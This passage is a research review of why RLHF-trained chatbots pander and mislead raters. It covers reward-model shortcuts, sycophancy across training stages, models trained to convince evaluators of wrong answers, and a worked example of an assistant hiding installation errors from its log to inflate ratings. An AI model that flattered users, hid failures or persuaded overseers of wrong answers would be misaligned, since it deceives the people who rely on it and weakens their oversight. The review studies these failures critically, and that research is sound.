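Shapira and colleagues leave this route out of their account of rater bias because they assume a reward model that can reproduce the raters' preferences on every prompt. Under that assumption, accurate raters would produce a negative gap on false claims. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, so they may learn some of this bonus, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn. Reward models also encode many facts, so any such bonus should do most harm on topics where they encode the fewest, such as obscure subjects or events in the user's own life.

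*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) deliberately planted this kind of shortcut by making the phrase "Yes, you are right." a sign of correctness in the training data, then tested reward models on data where the link had changed. In some tests, an ordinary reward model's performance differed by more than 0.15 from that of a model trained without the planted phrase. For a model designed to ignore such cues, the difference stayed within 0.05. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that when the training data contained many flattering answers, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model generally judged ordinary examples less accurately than two more robust designs. Both experiments show that reward models can learn the shortcut, but not how often they learn it from ordinary preference data.

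Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied reward models trained on a widely used preference dataset. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, vagueness or flattery. People then compared 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with three judgments per pair. On average, people mildly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favoured them (+0.36).

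Flattery didn't follow this pattern. The reward models scored the flattering version higher about as often as people preferred it, or slightly less, although their ratings differed from the human majority's choice on about 41% of individual pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models on examples that penalised flattery, this figure rose to 44%, because the models already favoured flattery no more than people did. The paper is good evidence that reward models learn shortcuts, but weak evidence that open flattery is one of them. Its flattering answers were also effusive, praising the user's "insightful question", and a reward model may score quiet endorsement of a mistake differently.

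*One Bias After Another* (2026) comes closer to that case. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's question and checked whether five reward models still preferred the correct one. They left out questions that a reward model got wrong without the suggestion. All five models had a statistically significant bias towards the user's wrong answers, though it was much weaker in four newer models than in an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

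### Does the reward gap predict what happens?

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the chatbot's earlier answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 corrections by instructing it to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

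Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all the reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the reward models scored corrections higher on average, so optimisation should have made the chatbot more accurate.

To test this, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a different chatbot. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on prompts with a negative gap. They also found that a version of this chatbot trained with reinforcement learning pandered more often than the version without that training.

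The sign test is easier to pass than it may seem, because the same reward model measured the gap and then picked the winning answers. The test shows that a gap found in one model's answers carries over to another's, but not that biased raters caused the gap, since the researchers collected no human ratings of these answers.

The figure of 30% to 40% is also uncertain. The two instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and a reward model may score an encouraging tone higher whether or not the answer is true. One of the reward models was built on DeBERTa, like the weakest model in *One Bias After Another*, and companies often use much larger reward models of their own. A positive gap may be rarer in larger models, but Shapira and colleagues found no improvement with size in the range they tested.

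### A penalty for agreement

If agreeing answers score too high, developers could subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues propose a corrected reward for prompts that contain a false claim:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the claim and 0 if it doesn't. In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 0.20, the same as the reward gap, and agreement falls from 76% back to 30%. The penalty stops training from increasing pandering but doesn't remove the pandering already present in the starting model. For the shortcut learned from accurate raters, $\lambda$ would be 1.39.

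Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that pander no more than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. It should therefore keep most of RLHF's benefits. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a single penalty for all false claims. This keeps pandering from rising on average, though it may still rise on some prompts and fall further than necessary on others.

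Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried this idea in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect pandering from a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted the probe's output from the reward and used the result to choose among up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. With the ordinary reward, choosing from more comments made the feedback depend more on whether the user liked the poem, but this dependence shrank with the corrected reward. They caution that probes can be brittle, and their method needs access to the reward model's internals.

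Shapira and colleagues' penalty also needs a detector that can recognise both that an answer agrees with the user, even if only implicitly, and that the user's claim is false. Penalising all agreement would punish warranted agreement too. In the example with accurate raters, subtracting 1.39 from every agreeing answer would give the same reward for accepting a true claim as for disputing it. *One Bias After Another* reports a similar problem in practice, where a linear correction to the reward models' internal activity, intended to remove the pull towards the user's answer, couldn't reduce faulty agreement without also reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems. A developer who could reliably recognise false claims might not need the penalty, because they could reward corrections directly.

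Training against a detector also encourages answers that it misses. A chatbot might stop saying the user is right and instead present only evidence that supports the user's view. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns more generally that correcting one bias in a reward model can shift optimisation pressure to another.

Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty keeps the benefits of RLHF in practice. The proofs for the penalty assume that training reaches the exact optimum of its objective, and the explanation of how ratings produce the gap assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that can assign any score. Real training stops short of the optimum, and optimisation can exploit errors in the reward model that the raters did not cause.

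### Pandering that raters didn't cause

A bias must exist before training can amplify it, and recent studies have looked for pandering at each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy after every stage. The table shows how often each model pandered, in percent. "Untuned" is the model after its initial training on text, and "examples" is the stage where it learns to imitate good answers.

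| Test | Model | Untuned | After examples | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoing the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
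| Protecting the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. Before that stage, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. This percentage slightly overstates how much pandering was already present, because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test. Counting only points above 50%, Tülu 3 had about 83% of its post-training excess before preference training began. Still, most of the pandering was in place before any preference training. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's echoing of opinions, came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

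Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other chatbots wrote many of the example answers, and those chatbots had been through preference training themselves. Some of the pandering learned from examples may therefore have started as a response to human feedback on an earlier model. The study also provides little evidence about human raters, because AI models chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3 and for about half of OLMo 3's preference data. For most of the rest, the developers counted a large model's answers as better than a small one's.

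The effect of training also depends on the kind of pandering. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families. When a prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even the untuned models moved towards that answer, and they moved more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training made the models favour their own answers more strongly, so the same claim changed fewer answers. However, the claim often influenced the models at least as much as before, so a fall in changed answers does not show that the influence has weakened.

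By contrast, when the user said only that an answer seemed wrong, the untuned models mostly kept it, while every later version abandoned correct answers more often. Even on the questions where they had been most confident, the released models gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. This habit grew at every training stage in OLMo 2, but in Tülu 3 it was strongest after training on example answers and then weakened, so preference training was not consistently the cause. Untuned models gave way far less often in Yao and colleagues' study than in Yang and colleagues', perhaps because Yang's simulated users went on to offer arguments and citations.

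Preference training can also increase pandering when the labels don't favour it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged OLMo 3 on questions it had answered correctly. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. (Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, with different questions and longer challenges.)

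The labels in OLMo 3's preference data were fairly accurate. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a premise, it was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% if it was false. Agreement was about equally common among chosen answers (5.9%) and rejected ones (6.4%). These data would therefore have done little to support a general reward for agreement, whether it came from biased raters or from the shortcut.

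Blank and colleagues traced the increase to the models that wrote the answers. In half of the data, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a chatbot that gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 chatbots trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the rates at which the two models gave in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the chatbots did.

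Almost none of the training examples contained an objection from the user, and the researchers found none in which the chatbot backed down. Training had rewarded whatever distinguished the large model's writing from the small one's, so the trained model also picked up the large model's other habits. The same reweighting can widen a reward gap of this kind, even though no rater ever preferred a pandering answer.

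Pandering also depends on the text a chatbot receives just before it answers. Many assistants store a profile of the user and add it to each conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message in which that user made a doubtful claim. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics without a profile slightly reduced agreement.

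No model's training changed during this experiment, so the increase came from the profile itself. How strongly a model responds to a profile may still depend on its training. If raters had rewarded answers that suited the user, the chatbot could use a description of the user to tailor its answers more closely. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this. Their profiles were also synthetic and placed directly before the question. When a long scientific conversation came between the profile and the question, agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with no added context.

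## What happens when raters cannot tell whether an answer is right?

A rater can want the accurate answer and still pick the wrong one, because checking takes time or knowledge the rater lacks. Someone comparing two explanations of a tax rule would have to look up the rule to know which is correct. A rater who doesn't look it up has to judge by visible features such as confidence, fluency, length and detail. The rater then prefers the answer that looks right, and training on that preference teaches the model to produce more answers that look right, whether or not they are true.

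A rater who wants the truth can still pick a convincing mistake. This differs from rewarding flattery, where the rater gets the pleasant answer they wanted. Asking raters to put accuracy first might reduce flattery, but it can't help someone who already believes they have chosen the accurate answer. The two failures occur together when a rater shares the user's false belief.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on checking. Suppose one answer in each pair is wrong but confident, and the other is right but hesitant. Raters check a fraction $c$ of the pairs and get those right. In the rest, they choose the confident answer 70% of the time. The wrong answer's overall chance of winning is:

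$$0.7\,(1 - c)$$

If raters check one pair in five, they choose the wrong answer 56% of the time. With uniform scores and $\beta = 10$, training would then raise the share of confident wrong answers from 30% to 83%. If they check two pairs in five, they choose the wrong answer 42% of the time, and the same training would cut that share to about 2%. Real training is more complicated because a reward model can also learn to favour confidence from pairs in which both answers are right. But a fairly small change in how often raters check could reverse what the chatbot learns.

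### How confident wording hides errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how an answer's tone affects the search for errors. The researchers had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. Crowd-workers marked the errors in each answer and were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

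Crowd-workers reported factual errors in more of the cautious answers (7.1%) than the authoritative ones (2.2%), while the researchers reported errors in more of the authoritative answers (24.6%) than the cautious ones (12.5%). The researchers were not neutral, since they were testing their own hypothesis. They also had only about 60 answers in each of five styles, so the difference between their two figures could be due to chance. But chance can't easily explain why crowd-workers reported so few errors in the authoritative answers.

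Raters also seem to form an overall impression first and then find faults to match it. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowd-workers an answer that a model had written to a different question. The crowd-workers rightly marked it irrelevant but also marked it less factual, although its facts had not changed. When a separate group gave overall scores, a refusal to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less.

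But signs of quality may persuade raters mainly when they are not overdone. In later work by Bharadwaj and colleagues, raters mildly disliked answers with exaggerated length, jargon or vagueness. Even in the 2023 study, people preferred longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

Hosking and colleagues found only tentative evidence that training exploits the weakness. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when raters gave their answers the same score. The two models differed in many other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the difference.

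### Does training teach models to convince raters?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the idea by comparing what people accepted before and after the models were trained. In one task, a small Llama 2 model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model of similar size wrote Python programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could write tests and run the code. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

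The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one built from people's ratings of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had mostly written a few simple tests in a pilot study.

After the AI's training, people approved of its answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The table shows the rise in approval, in percentage points, and the percentage of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

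| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The often-quoted results are the rises of 24.1 points for the first reward and 18.3 points for programs. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the rises.

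After training, the models' errors were harder to detect. When the question-answering model was wrong, it supported its choice with plausible invented statistics and argued consistently for one answer, whereas its earlier version had often contradicted itself. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied on their tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

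In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the experiment's code. The reward models for the question-answering task were not given the passage, so they could judge an argument only by how it sounded, and the chatbot received only the passage's opening. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to settle the question. Because the chatbot usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, the chatbot had little to learn except persuasion.

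Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Arena votes. This time both models received the full passage, a newer Llama model replaced the old one, and the chatbot reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So that pattern must have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

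Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't read everything either. This is a fair defence of using a reward model that never sees the passage, but a weaker defence of hiding most of the passage from the chatbot, which developers would normally try to avoid. The paper mentioned neither restriction.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title. People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the question-answering experiments don't show that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because they did not repeat the evaluation with people. Their improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and its remaining mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot. The programming result is stronger because its reward came from running the code. However, the software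 truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, and only ten people evaluated the results.

### When raters see only part of what happened

A reward model that scores an argument without the passage is an extreme case of a common situation. Chatbots now search the web, run software and edit files, and the person rating the result sees only some of that work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches in such cases. They assume that the rater fills in the missing part with a guess, and then rates the result by its expected value:

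$$\text{rated value}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here $o$ is what the rater sees, $s$ is something that may have happened, $G(s)$ is how good $s$ would really be, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability the rater gives to $s$ after seeing $o$. Training then favours whatever produces observations that the rater scores highly.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. An assistant that leaves errors visible earns an average of 0.5, and its average rating is also 0.5. An assistant that hides errors earns an average of 0. But suppose the rater thinks an empty log means a 90% chance that the assistant never tried and a 10% chance that it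 hid a failure. The rater then values the empty log at −0.6, and the assistant's average rating is 2.7.

Training on these ratings teaches the assistant to hide its errors, even though the rater in this example would penalize any concealment they noticed. To prevent this, the rater would have to believe that more than five in six silent logs concealed a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the assistant gets better ratings by making the rater overestimate its performance more. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an assistant wastes effort proving that it did well. If a suspicious rater assumes that the assistant skipped any step it didn't report, training can favour a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not read. Chatbots may pad answers with unnecessary working and references for a similar reason.

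The main theorem applies when the behaviour that earns the best ratings is not really the best, and the behaviour that is really best does not earn the best ratings. In that case, the top-rated behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, that raters give unlimited and consistent feedback, and that training reaches its optimum. The theorem does not predict how large the harm will be.

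More ratings of the same kind don't solve the problem, because a rater who can't distinguish two events gives no information about their separate values. Lang and colleagues also tried a method that takes the rater's beliefs into account, and it found the best behaviour in three of four simple cases where ordinary RLHF failed, though one of those successes was luck. The method needs an exact description of what the rater believes, which no company has for real people. It is more practical to give raters more information by letting them question the model, inspect some cases in full, or wait until the outcome is known.

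### Giving raters evidence

Researchers have tried several ways to help people check answers. Their recent experiments measure how accurate people's judgments become, but don't train a chatbot on those judgments. In the most detailed experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind asked crowd-workers whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Different groups of crowd-workers saw different parts of this output.

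The most important test covered the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had the lowest confidence. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of them, while crowd-workers without help were right on 69.3%. Crowd-workers were right on 73.3% when they saw the search results and selected quotations but no explanation or verdict. This evidence raised their accuracy when the fact-checker's unseen verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3% without help) and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Search results without the selected quotations made no clear difference.

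People trusted the fact-checker too much when its reasoning and verdict were added. Their accuracy rose to about 85% when the fact-checker was right but fell below that of unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Jain and colleagues then accepted the fact-checker's verdict where it was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of people who had evidence. This combination reached 91.3% on the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% for the combination when people had no evidence. Part of the two-point difference between having and not having evidence may come from practice, because the group with evidence could include people from earlier rounds.

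By a later round, practice had raised the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped these more experienced raters on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Experienced raters may therefore label less accurately with a tool that helps new ones.

Searching online can also mislead raters. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people checked GPT-4's long answers by researching them online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. Extra research guidance from GPT-4 gave no overall advantage. One possible reason is that people who start from a model's answer tend to look for evidence that supports it, and the web contains some for most claims.

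### Critiques and misplaced trust

In another approach, a model lists the faults it finds in an answer, and the rater reads this critique before deciding. OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early example. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. *ExCritique* (2026) tested an interface that helps people inspect large numbers of AI-written explanations. In a short, timed task, participants found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool. This result is encouraging, but a tool that draws attention to faults could also lead raters to flag more sound explanations as faulty.

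The objection to critiques is that people may accept them without judging them. Recchia and colleagues' other experiment shows how hard it is to use a model's advice well. They gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, and let them talk to a chatbot that they knew was usually right. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the chatbot's answer every time would have scored 75%. Participants trusted the chatbot enough to improve, but they weren't good enough at telling when to reject its advice.

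Raters who read an AI-written critique may also anchor on it, as *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests after a tiny trial. Four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial, with only four people and one paper, is too small to prove that the critique anchored the ratings.

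Anchoring would matter for training because raters who read the same critique can share its mistakes. Majority votes work when raters make different mistakes. In Jain and colleagues' first round, majority voting raised unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. If a critique leads everyone to the same wrong verdict, a vote can't correct it, and the agreement makes a bad label look reliable.

### Debate between models

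In a debate, two copies of a model defend different answers and respond to each other over several rounds, then the rater decides between them. This is meant to make a false claim harder to defend, because an equally capable opponent is looking for its weak points. Recchia and colleagues tested a simple version by showing half of their participants arguments for both answers before their conversation with the model. These participants moved less towards the model's preferred answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

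Two studies have tested full debates on people with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views about COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Both studies compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right or the wrong answer at random.

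The table gives the percentage of correct judgments before and after.

| Study and help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, debate then weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |

Hearing only one side can mislead a rater. When Rahman and colleagues' single adviser argued for a falsehood against people who had started out right, only 49.3% of their final judgments were still right. When it defended a mistake that the person already believed, about 81% of the judgments stayed wrong. A pandering chatbot does much the same thing, and the person has little chance of noticing. When the adviser correctly challenged a mistake, people changed their minds 74.7% of the time.

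Debate made people more accurate in both studies, but judgments that are 57.6% accurate would still make poor training labels. The vote in the last row gave more weight to more confident people and came from a reanalysis of existing judgments. This weighting relies on confident judgments being more accurate, as they were in Carro and colleagues' study. Judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments. Optimisation could weaken that link. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, training increased the share of wrong arguments that evaluators accepted with complete confidence.

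Debate does not always help. Jain and colleagues tested a one-round version in which people saw one complete fact-check arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. These people were no more accurate than people without help. Carro and colleagues review earlier research in which debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

The debaters in these two studies also had not been trained to win over human judges. Such training might reward either sound refutation or rhetoric that misleads judges. Carro and colleagues cite mixed evidence from experiments with AI judges. In one, debate training improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

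### Expert raters

Companies can also hire raters who know the subject. An expert recognises some errors immediately and knows which details to check, so each check takes less time. There is little direct evidence for this. Hosking and colleagues reported far more errors than their crowd-workers did, but they also knew the experiment's purpose and checked with unusual care. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study knew Python well, yet with ten minutes per program they accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs.

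Training ordinary raters may achieve some of the same benefit. The practised raters in Jain and colleagues' study gained 7.6 points without any tool. Quotations had added 4.0 points for less experienced people, though on a harder set of sentences.

Human knowledge also becomes less of an advantage as models improve. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either the chatbot or people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot did worse than those who exchanged one or none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the successful participants answered the questions they already knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy helps less as models learn more facts, and it gives raters no way to catch mistakes outside their own knowledge.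 An expert may be more suspicious than a novice of a log that shows no errors, but neither can see an error the assistant has hidden.

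## How do the question and the rating screen change the ratings?

The wording and layout of the screen can affect a rating even when the rater has the time and knowledge to check the answer. Survey researchers have studied this problem for sixty years and found that people often form a preference while answering a question, using whatever the question brings to mind, instead of reporting one they already hold. Many of the labels used to train chatbots are unstable in the same way. There is much less evidence that particular screens push raters towards pleasing answers.

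### Answers without a settled preference

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often barely related. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some preference labels are non-attitudes too.

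Other labels are constructed preferences. The rater does weigh real considerations, but the presentation affects which ones come to mind. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. A constructed preference carries some information, but a different rating screen might have produced a different preference.

Raters can also understand the question differently. Suppose a user shares a weak cover letter, and the screen asks which of two comments on it is more helpful. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the comment that lists the letter's faults. Another takes it to mean supportive and picks the comment that praises the letter. Both are sincere, and each might make the same choice every time. If most raters read the word as "supportive", the reward model learns to score the praise higher, even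 though a clearer question might have reversed the result.

Annotators often disagree strongly, whatever the cause. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of the examples in one dataset and 15% in another.

### Checking for consistency

Researchers can find unstable labels by showing a rater the same item again, either unchanged, reworded, or with the answers reordered, and checking whether the judgment holds. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators scored how harmful requests were.

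In 20% of 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a stock greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues class the first case as a non-attitude. They class the second as a constructed preference, because a neutral answer can look either balanced or evasive.

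PluriHarms contained three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. An annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of these comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

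When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. They also report in their abstract that this filtering moved the mean ratings by more than 13 points. In their detailed analysis, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

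The filter may select for strictness as well as care. An annotator who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent even if they don't read closely. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered labels, so their results don't show whether filtering would improve one.

They also did not measure pandering, and consistency checks may be poorly suited to finding it. A rater who always prefers the flattering answer, or who always reads "helpful" as "supportive", passes every check. Removing inconsistent raters could even increase the share of labels from people who consistently prefer flattery.

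### Swapped choices and flipped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how closely raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

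Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then displayed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet instead, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because each swap came after the participant had clicked, and an ordinary rating system would have stored the right choice. The page also showed only one answer, with nothing to remind participants of the other. Of the explanations, 34.5% matched the answer the participant had chosen and 21% matched the one swapped in, so some people remembered their reasons even though they didn't report the swap.

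The result casts doubt on requiring written reasons as a safeguard. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, require annotators to justify each preference in about 10 to 50 words. This may make people read more carefully, but Wu's participants could write a plausible justification for a choice they had never made.

Repeating a comparison tests more directly whether people's preferences are stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices originally marked "slightly better" were so unstable that the paper used only those marked "much better" to test its models.

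Wu also tested how unstable labels affect a reward model by randomly flipping some of the labels in HH-RLHF before training. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller of two reward models lost 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered test pairs. It lost 2.5 points with 20% flipped and 4.5 with 30%. Accuracy fell sharply, by 17.4 points, only with 50% flipped, when the labels carried no information.

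Accuracy holds up because random flips shrink a preference without reversing it. If a share $p$ of raters prefer one answer and a share $f$ of labels flip, that answer's new share is:

$$p' = p(1-f) + (1-p)f$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $f = 0.2$, the share falls to 0.62, and the best-fitting gap between the two scores falls from 0.85 to 0.49. The accuracy test counts only which answer scores higher, and that stays the same. In Wu's experiment, the average gap halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

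As the labels became less informative, the smaller model relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped. A company that tracked only accuracy could easily miss this change.

This doesn't show that unstable labels cause pandering. Random flips pull every preference towards an even split, whether raters favour agreement or correction. But they can make training less effective at reducing a habit the model already has. Suppose a chatbot initially agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the correction. With uniform scores and $\beta = 1$, training cuts agreement to 16%. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, agreement falls only to 21%.

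Instability in real ratings may not be random. Undecided raters might drift towards the friendlier answer, and the labels on close pairs have a large effect on the reward model. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model's ranking changed on about 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were reversed at random. But Wu did not check whether the unstable choices favoured agreement.

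### Changing only the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the question participants were asked about a simple driving game and kept the rest of the task the same. In the game, a vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules, then compared pairs of short routes. A short route can score higher while taking the vehicle away from its destination, so the higher-scoring route doesn't always show better driving.

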